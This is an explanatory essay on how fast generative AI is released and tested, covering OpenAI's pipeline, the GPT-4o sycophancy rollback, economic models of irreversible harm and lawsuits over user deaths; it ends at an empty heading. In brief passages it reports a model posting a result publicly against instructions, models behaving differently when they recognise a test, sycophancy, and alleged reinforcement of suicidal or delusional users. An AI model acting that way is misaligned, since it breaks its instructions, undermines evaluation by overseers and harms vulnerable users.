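# Release speed and safety testing of generative AI: changes that can be undone and harms that cannot

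## How generative AI systems are tested, released and withdrawn

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. The best known are the chatbots ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google), Grok (xAI) and Meta AI. Companies change these systems often, by introducing a new model, adding a feature or slightly adjusting the chatbot's manner, and they must decide how much to test each change before releasing it. More testing can find faults before users do, but it also delays the release, which loses the company revenue and ground to competitors and postpones any good the product would do.

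How much a fault in a released AI system matters depends on what the company can undo. A company can often withdraw a faulty model or feature within days, but it cannot undo a death, call back a sexual image that strangers have already copied, or retrieve a model that anyone was free to download. Lasting harm is harm that remains after the company has withdrawn the system that caused it.

Each system is built around a model, a vast collection of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research on AI risks, explains that the developer runs an enormous body of text, images or other material through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This pre-training takes weeks or months. The developer then refines the model for its intended use,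 which is called post-training, and combines it with other components, such as a chat window, web search and filters that block certain requests or answers. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. A company can therefore change how a system behaves without retraining any model, for instance by tightening a filter.

### One update from training to the public

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company's updates reached users in the spring of that year. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that had made the chatbot far too eager to please.

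OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model and first trains it further on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Staff often test many small changes separately and then combine them into a single candidate, which also needs testing because changes that look good alone may interact. During this process, developers save checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that may differ from the version they release.

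The candidate then enters pre-release testing, which here means every check of a model or feature before the public can use it. Automated evaluations give the model prepared prompts and score its answers on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. In expert trials, experienced staff who know the company's written rules for model behaviour talk to the candidate and judge whether its responses seem right. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and uses them to catch problems that the automated evaluations miss. Separate safety evaluations mainly test whether a malicious user could get harmful help from the model, but also how it answers questions about subjects like suicide and health.

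For its most advanced models, and for products that bring new risks, OpenAI adds red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output or behaviour. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI developers describe their safety practices, the company reported that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on GPT-4o before its launch. They had access to various checkpoints over several months. Testing checkpoints before launch gives a developer time to act on the findings, and OpenAI (2024) described turning weaknesses in earlier checkpoints into evaluations for later ones. However, the findings may concern a model somewhat different from the one released to the public.

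The last step is an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. These measure what people like and how much they use the product, but don't directly measure whether it is good for them.

A company that decides to release a system can do so in steps. In a staged release, it decides before each step whether to extend the system to more users or add capability. With restricted access, it limits a model or some of its functions to selected, vetted users. An ordinary gradual rollout may be much quicker than either. OpenAI began sending out the GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished by Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and on Monday they began a rollback, which means replacing a released version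 with an earlier one. The rollback took about 24 hours. For big launches, OpenAI also publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

The sequence now includes more steps inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the path into research, where engineers confine models to isolated computing environments, then closely monitored internal deployment, and finally external deployment. Testing also continues after launch. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes schedules for evaluation during training, before deployment and after it.

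### Which checks can block a launch

A bad result on a blocking check is enough to stop a launch, while managers may weigh the results of other checks against the rest of the evidence. In OpenAI's spring 2025 process, safety evaluations were blocking. Scores for general ability, expert trials and the A/B test only informed the decision, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to hold up a release. There was therefore no set rule for how much an expert's unease about a model's manner should count against favourable numbers. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

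Stricter rules apply to catastrophic risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group may recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Even under these rules, people who are also responsible for the business decide what happens after a failed check. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was revising the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. The version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues compared with others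 forbids release at "high" risk and requires Meta to stop development at "critical" risk.

Such rules cover a narrow range of harms. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, and commits in it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One user's suicide falls far below that threshold, so ordinary safety evaluations have to catch anything in a chatbot that might contribute to one. Bengio and colleagues also observe that companies' frameworks give less emphasis to sexual images made without the subject's consent, and that no standardised external audits exist to show whether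 companies follow their own rules. OpenAI began to allow some outside scrutiny in November 2026. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

A chatbot is harder to test than a conventional program such as payroll software. A payroll tester knows the right answer for each input, and a program that passes will normally pass again if its code and operating conditions stay the same. Chatbot users can type anything, and most requests have many acceptable answers and many bad ones. Because a model learns its behaviour from data, engineers cannot find a fault by reading through written instructions. Most systems also choose each word partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the same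 prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Testers therefore cannot rely on a single pass and have to estimate how often a fault occurs, which requires very large samples when the fault is rare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for estimating how often a new model will behave in unwanted ways. Engineers take recent conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's reply and have the candidate model write a new one. They then count the faults. Across about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15, or as fewer than 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The estimates are useful before a launch for common faults, but the method cannot be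 expected to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. It also relies on conversations that people had with an older model, and a more capable one may attract new uses.

The method also tests one reply at a time, although some faults develop only over a long exchange. Each answer becomes part of the model's input for the next, and the developer's instructions recede further into the past. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a report on a model that works unattended for long periods, OpenAI acknowledged that its models followed earlier instructions less reliably as a run grew longer, and that use inside the company had revealed failures its existing evaluations missed. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers must combine testing with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. OpenAI has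 a commercial interest in that conclusion because it favours release. However, the evidence for it is a failure of the company's own tests, and that evidence supports only release to a few people under observation.

Another difficulty is that models often write that they are being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled standard evaluations as tests almost every time, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it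 what the evaluation was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results considerably. Test scores can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly treats fixed evaluations as a measure of known risks, and adds monitoring during training and use, as well as audits in which testers search for failures.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

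When companies and their critics call a release reversible or irreversible, they may be referring to whether the company can withdraw the system, whether it can recall copies of the system or its output, or whether it can undo the system's effects on people.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends mostly on where it runs. OpenAI could replace the GPT-4o update for every ChatGPT user because the model ran as a service under its control. From here on, a reversible release means one that the developer can withdraw from everyone who uses it. Its advantage is what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. A release with open weights is not reversible, because the model's numerical parameters are published for anyone to download, run and modify, and the developer cannot withdraw copies on other people's computers.

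A generative AI system's outputs can remain in circulation after the system is withdrawn. During the internal trial described above, OpenAI's model posted a research result to a public website against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the idea and used it in their own work. This caused no harm, but a sexual image of a real person can persist in the same way. Once others have saved the image, it will continue to circulate even if the company disables the feature that made it.

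Restoration concerns the person harmed. A customer who loses money through a chatbot's mistake can receive compensation, but nothing can restore a user who has died. A fully reversible release can still cause lasting harm, because a private conversation may lead someone to an irreversible act even if it leaves no copies in circulation.

### Exposure

The damage a fault can do before the developer corrects it depends first on exposure, the number of people a system reaches multiplied by the time to correction. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience in April 2025 at 500 million people a week. The faulty update was fully in place for about four days, from the end of the rollout to the end of the rollback, so exposure was at most 2 billion person-days. The true figure is lower because many weekly users do not open the product every day. If a company instead gave the same update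 to 1% of users and watched them for four weeks, the trial would last seven times as long but produce at most 140 million person-days, about a fourteenth as much.

Rare faults also become regular events when a system has many users. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a test run of a million would probably miss. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 50 times a week. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems weekly by early 2026. A company that runs its model centrally can replace it for all its users almost at once, which exposes them all to the same fault before the experience of the first few can protect the rest.

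The rollback took one of the four days in April 2025, and the other three went on noticing the problem and deciding what to do about it. Those steps could easily take longer where users enjoy the faulty behaviour or never learn that anything is wrong. Exposure measures only the opportunity for harm. The harm itself also depends on how often the fault appears, how serious it is and who encounters it, since an answer that most adults would dismiss may be dangerous to someone in a crisis. With open weights, the time to correction has no upper limit, because the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

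## When lasting harm justifies a slower release

The argument for delaying an irreversible decision comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that a planner could preserve or develop before anyone knew how much people would come to value it. Because the planner can develop the land later but cannot undo development, preserving it is worth more than current estimates of costs and benefits suggest, provided that better information may arrive before the next decision. Environmental economists call this extra value quasi-option value. Even a planner who does not mind risk and cares only about the average outcome should count it.

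Claude Henry, also in 1974, showed that a rational person who expects to know more before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, people who made investment decisions in a laboratory behaved as Henry predicted. Economists have since debated how far the result extends to decisions about how much to commit, rather than whether to commit at all. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the effect holds more widely than many had recognised, but fails when people care strongly about keeping their consumption steady over time. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that waiting gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty.

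Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave managers a simpler rule in his letter to shareholders for 2015. He wrote that irreversible decisions ("one-way doors") call for slow, careful deliberation, while a small group can make reversible ones ("two-way doors") quickly. He warned that large companies tend to use the slow procedure for both and so experiment too little. The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the company may be able to reverse a release that has already done a user lasting harm.

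### A two-period example

Suppose a company has a new chatbot feature with a 0.2 chance of being harmful. In each period, a harmless feature produces a benefit of 10 and a harmful one a net loss of 30. These figures include the effects on the company, users and everyone else. Benefits and losses in the second period count as much as those in the first. A full release reveals by the end of the first period whether the feature is harmful.

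| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now; withdrawal ends the harm | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |
| Release now; harm persists after withdrawal | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | 4 |
| Wait for a conclusive test | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then release | 0 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | 2 |
| Trial on 1% of users that reveals any fault; harm persists | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 | 8 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 30 = 7.94 | 7.96 |

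Waiting for the test gives up an expected benefit of 8 in the first period. It avoids an expected harm of 6 if withdrawing the feature would have ended the harm, or 12 if the harm would have continued through the second period. The company should therefore release the feature at once in the first case and wait in the second, although the odds, the benefits and the test are the same in both. Waiting has an expected value of 8 with a conclusive test and 2 if the company learns nothing, so the option value of waiting is 6.

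Whether the harm lasts affects the decision only when the chance of harm is between about 14% and 25%. If that chance is *p*, the company gives up 10(1 − *p*) by waiting and avoids 30*p* when withdrawal ends the harm, so immediate release is better if *p* is below 25%. When the harm persists, the company avoids 60*p* by waiting, and the limit falls to one in seven, or about 14%. Below 14% the company should release in either case, and above 25% it should wait in either case. The example understates permanent harm because it stops after two periods, and each further period of harm would add another 6 to the expected loss from releasing now.

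The 1% trial achieves almost as much as a conclusive test because it exposes few people and still gives the company the full benefit of a harmless feature in the second period. However, the figure of 7.96 assumes that testing on 1% of users is enough to reveal the fault.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Economic models of AI adoption differ on how society learns about harm. In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), a new technology either leads to a disaster at some unknown date or never does. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen, however many industries use the technology. An industry that has adopted the technology before a disaster may be unable to stop using it, so the best policy in the model is gradual adoption, starting with the industries where misuse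 would do the least damage.

Their numerical illustration assumes an initial 20% chance of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot then switch back. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. If the technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for more caution because the potential damage grows with the technology's capability, and because a short delay matters less to the total value of the future when growth is high. These figures concern the spread of a technology through an entire economy under assumed risks, so they cannot be used to decide how many weeks a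 company should test a chatbot.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage to society. A uniform tax can slow them down, but it cannot change the order in which industries adopt, which is a problem if the uses that harm society most harm the adopting company least. They therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk industries adopt the technology but bars high-risk ones from using it until a set date. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse or safe use, which their main model leaves out.

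Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, known as learning by doing. In his model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it rises in proportion to the scale of adoption. A wide release therefore exposes harm sooner. If adoption is reversible, this can make the release worthwhile even when its immediate expected value is negative. Suppose that in the two-period example only a release could reveal the fault, and that withdrawal would end the harm. Releasing the feature would then have a positive expected value over the two periods if the chance of harm was below 40%, although above 25% the company should expect a loss in the first period.

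When adoption is irreversible, Gans concludes that a planner who would release to everyone if there were no prospect of learning should instead hold back somewhat, while one who would release to nobody may want a limited release in order to learn. In the example, the value of a limited release depends heavily on how likely it is to reveal a fault. If the harm persists and the company first releases the feature to a share *x* of its users, with a chance *x* of discovering any fault, the expected total is 2 + 8*x* − 6*x*². The best first release is then to two-thirds of users, worth about 4.67. A 1% trial is worth only 2.08 because it would miss the fault 99 times out of 100. The same trial was worth 7.96 when it was certain to reveal the fault.

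The more accurate figure depends on the fault. In April 2025, one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users was 5 million people, more than enough to reveal a common error in its answers. Other effects appear only when a large part of society uses a system. Gans gives the example of education, where generative AI may at first make assessment harder and discourage students, but later provide new and personal ways to learn. Researchers can measure direct effects on individual students in a laboratory, but not how schools and students will eventually adapt to one another. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work for general readers, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it.

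Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study trials more directly. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to a small group before deciding whether to release it to everyone. In the main version, a trial provides the same information whatever its size, but the short-run effects are an imperfect guide to the long-run ones. The developer also bears only a small part of any harm to society. A regulator could charge it for damage after the fact, but a company with limited liability ignores damage beyond the most it can be made to pay. Charging for expected damage in advance requires the regulator to know what the developer believes about the risk, which the developer has reason to conceal. They therefore examine combining trials with regulatory approval. This lets society benefit from AI while limiting the danger, though it does not guarantee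 the most efficient choice. The model assumes that an algorithm stops affecting people once the developer withdraws it, so it excludes lasting harm to those who took part in the trial.

### Adaptive speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by doing with learning by waiting. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, either by developing it further or deploying it more widely. Both scale and time provide information, and some side effects become visible only after the technology has been widely used for long enough. Because the company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, it is willing to take risks that society would reject.

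The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale the technology by each date, which the regulator revises as information arrives. The company can choose any scale up to the cap without paying a tax, but may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. For a chatbot feature, such a cap might allow 1% of users in the first month and 10% in the second, depending on the results of the first. This resembles a staged release, except that in a staged release the company sets its own limits and can change them.

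The first of the paper's two theorems states that the adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know what the company privately learns or how much the company's interests favour risk. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than the regulator's preferred path. A better-informed company might choose to stay below the limit. Since it is less concerned about harm than society is, any news bad enough to slow it down would also give society a reason to slow down. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the worst-case result.

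The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. If the technology can have only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the guarantee and remains worth following after any sequence of events. Under any other policy with the same guarantee, the regulator could reach a point where switching to another policy would never be worse from then on and would sometimes be better. Companies would then have reason to doubt that the regulator would stick to the original rules.

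Both theorems depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the technology is either good or bad, and that a bad one does more harm the further the company scales it. The company must always know at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator must be able to observe how far the company has scaled the technology and enforce the cap. The theorems also assume that the level of the technology can never fall. This last assumption fits open weights much better than a hosted chatbot, although it may also be a reasonable approximation where the harm to users is permanent.

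Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from continued scaling. This judgement concerns harm to society as a whole and is weak evidence about the risk to an individual user.

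### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI favours releasing gradually more capable systems and using the experience of each to improve the next, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a gradual transition gives people, governments and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it while the stakes are relatively low.

The argument for early release is strong if the alternative is to keep systems in the laboratory while they improve. Evaluations alone miss some failures, as OpenAI found with its long-horizon model. A developer that held back several generations of models would eventually release a much more capable system with safeguards that no real user had tried to get around. Early releases let the developer find and correct weaknesses in systems that can do less damage. Gans's analysis of reversible adoption supports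 this, since delay also postpones the discovery of harm.

Releasing a system in small steps means a company can find some faults before they reach most users. If 5 million people each have one conversation with a chatbot, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 500 times. Extending the release to 500 million people would multiply the harm by a hundred, but the company would learn little more about that fault. The two-day rollout of the GPT-4o update left very little time to learn from early use.

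Iterative deployment also relies on early failures being small enough to recover from. A company can learn from a user's death and make its product safer for others, but this doesn't help the user who died. OpenAI acknowledged in the same 2023 essay that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, in which case it would change its plans considerably.

### Lost benefits, weak tests and rivals

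Even when delay prevents harm, it also postpones a feature's benefits. In the example with persistent harm, if a harmless feature produced a benefit of more than 15 per period instead of 10, immediate release would be better than waiting for a conclusive test. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, adds that delay may mean missing an opportunity that does not return. For example, if a company waits six months to release a feature that helps people recognise a medical emergency, people whom the feature could have saved may die in the meantime. A company must therefore compare the lasting harm a release may cause with the lasting harm it may prevent.

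Real tests are rarely conclusive. If a test finds a fraction *q* of faults and never rejects a harmless feature, waiting for its result is worth 2 + 6*q*. Immediate release is worth 4 when harm persists, so the test must find more than a third of faults to justify the delay. A 1% trial must also find more than a third of faults to be better than a full release. If it has a 50% chance of revealing a fault, it is worth 4.99, compared with 7.96 for a conclusive trial and 4 for a full release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) derives a similar condition for firms considering whether to adopt AI, in which a pilot is better than waiting when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

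Small trials are least likely to reveal harms that are rare or slow to develop. A larger trial helps find a rare fault, but a harm that takes six months to develop will not appear in a four-week trial, even one with millions of users. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could develop this slowly. A longer trial may reveal the problem, but it also exposes participants for longer, so the company has to decide in advance what signs of lasting harm would make it stop.

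A rival may release a similar feature while the company waits. Waiting then prevents less harm but also gives up less benefit, because some people will get both from the rival. In the example with persistent harm, waiting for a conclusive test is better than immediate release by 4. If a rival would supply an identical feature to half of the users anyway, the advantage falls to 2, but waiting is still better for society. The company may prefer to release, since it could lose those customers permanently. Competition gives society a reason for an early release if the rival's product is more dangerous and the company's own would draw users away from it, though the company has an interest in believing that this is the case.

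### When to do the safety work

A company may also argue that it should postpone some of its safety work because it will know more about the risks later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this choice for a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable models and safety research. The harm it considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the risk of this grows with each month a model is in use and with each advance to a more capable one.

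Safety research done later may be more productive, and its findings have less time to become outdated as models change. But until the research is done, the laboratory works without the protection it would provide. Gan compares early and late pauses of the same length, with the same share of computing power devoted to safety. Postponing the pause is worthwhile only if the added value of later research outweighs the added risk from the unprotected period. A cap on monthly risk may rule out a late pause altogether, because the pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the cap. The same problem arises when a company plans to use data from real conversations to improve a chatbot's safeguards after launch. The data may make the work more effective, but the first users go without the improvements.

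The paper also limits how long a laboratory can delay. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading laboratory stopped. Gan therefore allows each stage to arrive at most 12 months late, so an 18-month programme could take up to 30 months. Without further safety research, the final model in his scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap permits. Reducing the danger to the cap would take at least 17 months, even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety.

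One way to meet both limits is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. The available computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest research productivity at which Gan shows that this works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. These percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

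### Which harms count as lasting

A rule that demands more caution for irreversible harm must define "irreversible". In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves in only one direction. Someone who wastes an afternoon on a chatbot's bad advice cannot get that time back, but few people would delay a launch for that reason. The forum post on option value treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much an effect would fade on its own and how much of it people could undo if they tried.

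*Beyond Remediation*, a preprint on AI governance, proposes a threshold called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. It defines a harm as effectively irreversible if nobody can restore what was lost to an equivalent working state within a period relevant to governance. It then sorts harms into four groups, each with its own response:

- For harm from a product that someone can repair, the usual remedies apply.
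- For irreversible harm limited to particular people or places, the company faces strict liability, which means it must pay even if it was not careless.
- For irreversible harm that spreads through society, the company must build precautions into the system in advance. These include human oversight that others can trace, records of where content came from, and interface features that slow users down.
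- For job losses caused by AI that works as intended, governments respond with economic policy.

Under this scheme, a death that a chatbot contributed to would probably lead to strict liability, because it is irreversible but affects a particular person and family. In a separate paper, Gans found that measures applied after the fact, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful before a release, but Guerreiro and colleagues point out that it is a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company can be forced to pay. A single fault in a service with hundreds of millions of users could also contribute to many separate deaths. If regulators classified each death as a local harm, the scheme would not require precautions against the fault before release, no matter how many people it eventually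 affected.

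## GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and the lawsuits over user deaths

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it in ChatGPT for 21 months. It could have withdrawn the model at any time, but the families of several users who died say it acted too late for them. They accuse the company of rushing its safety tests to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denies that its chatbot caused the deaths, and no court has yet decided who is right.

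### The week of testing

The fullest account of the launch is a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three anonymous sources familiar with the matter told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests to meet it. The company invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. One of the three sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

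A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took place within a single week. He maintained that a week was enough to complete them but conceded that it had "squeezed" the team, and said that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. He said that in April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. By his account, the team also held rehearsals in the weeks before the launch and lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, but had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

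Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said that OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The company promised to allow more time in future, but it shortened its testing of some later models.

The subject of these tests matters more to the lawsuits than their length. The tests were the first major use of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which at the time defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people. They therefore did not cover the risk of a chatbot responding badly to one desperate user. Outside red teamers had also started testing GPT-4o in early March, about two months before the launch, so that week was not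 OpenAI's only testing of the model. The staff who complained about the rush expected the model to pass.

OpenAI published the results in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch. Under the rules in the card, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Until the card came out, outsiders using the model could not compare the decision to release it with the company's scores.

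The evidence that OpenAI chose the date because of Google is weaker. The Post's report does not mention Google's event. The claim appears in a complaint by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the deadline forward to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible". PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* reports their allegation that Google was about to launch a competing Gemini model on 14 May, that Altman chose the day before, and that months of planned safety evaluation were cut to seven days. The timing suggests a link to Google's launch but does not prove one. The Post's sources confirm the seven days but do not mention a plan for months of tests.

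The plaintiffs may find better evidence in internal messages and testimony. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, has written that he expects to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, resigned over it. Gizmodo noted that Sutskever left the day after the launch, but the claim that he left because of it remains an allegation. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, resigned within days and publicly criticized OpenAI's priorities in general, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

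### Who is suing, and on what grounds

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. The main suits since then fall into a few groups.

| Suit | Filed | Harm alleged | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | August 2025 | Suicide of Adam Raine, 16 | San Francisco Superior Court |
| Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking, Fox | November 2025 | Deaths of four people aged 17, 23, 26 and 48 | Superior courts in San Francisco and Los Angeles |
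| Brooks, Irwin, Madden | November 2025 | Psychological harm to three people who survived | Superior courts in San Francisco and Los Angeles |
| First County Bank | December 2025 | Killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg | San Francisco Superior Court |
| Lyons | December 2025 | Soelberg's suicide | Federal court in San Francisco |
| Carrier | June 2026 | Suicide of Alice Carrier, 24 | San Francisco Superior Court |
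| Florida | June 2026 | Harm to the public from an unsafe product | Florida state court |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | False assurances of safety; misuse of children's data | A court in each state |
| Habib, Hill, Works | October 2026 | Suicide of Mathias Habib, 15; psychosis in two adults | San Francisco Superior Court |

Most of the private suits treat ChatGPT as a defective consumer product and seek to hold OpenAI strictly liable for its design and for failing to warn users. The Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Many plaintiffs also claim negligence, which requires showing that OpenAI did not take reasonable care. The company's haste before the launch is most relevant to this claim.

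In a petition published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for the seven plaintiffs of November 2025 allege that the chatbot's defects include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy, affirmation of whatever the user feels, constant encouragement to keep talking, and availability at any hour. Each feature may be harmless or even useful alone, but the plaintiffs argue that together they made vulnerable people dependent on the chatbot and displaced their human relationships. They also argue that OpenAI neither tested for this properly nor warned anyone.

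The four November suits over deaths also rely on criminal law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), all four allege a breach of California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblin suit adds manslaughter. The plaintiffs bring these as civil claims under negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law meant to protect people can itself count as negligence.

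Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. A state may be able to prove deception without proving that a conversation caused a particular death. The eight suits also accuse OpenAI of moving from one model to the next with too little testing. They share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed separately. Florida has also sued, alleging product liability and failure to warn, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims and could rule differently.

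Some plaintiffs are suing over violence against people who may never have used the chatbot. Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Both their estates say ChatGPT strengthened his delusion that she was plotting against him. OpenAI also faces suits in Florida over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

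In another California suit, the plaintiff says that OpenAI did know about the danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes her allegation that the company deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for dangerous activity, and that a human safety team restored it the next day. She also says that she reported him herself, and that OpenAI acknowledged her report was serious but took no further action. If she is right, longer testing of the model would not have helped her, because the company's systems had already flagged the account and its staff wrongly restored it.

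### OpenAI's defence

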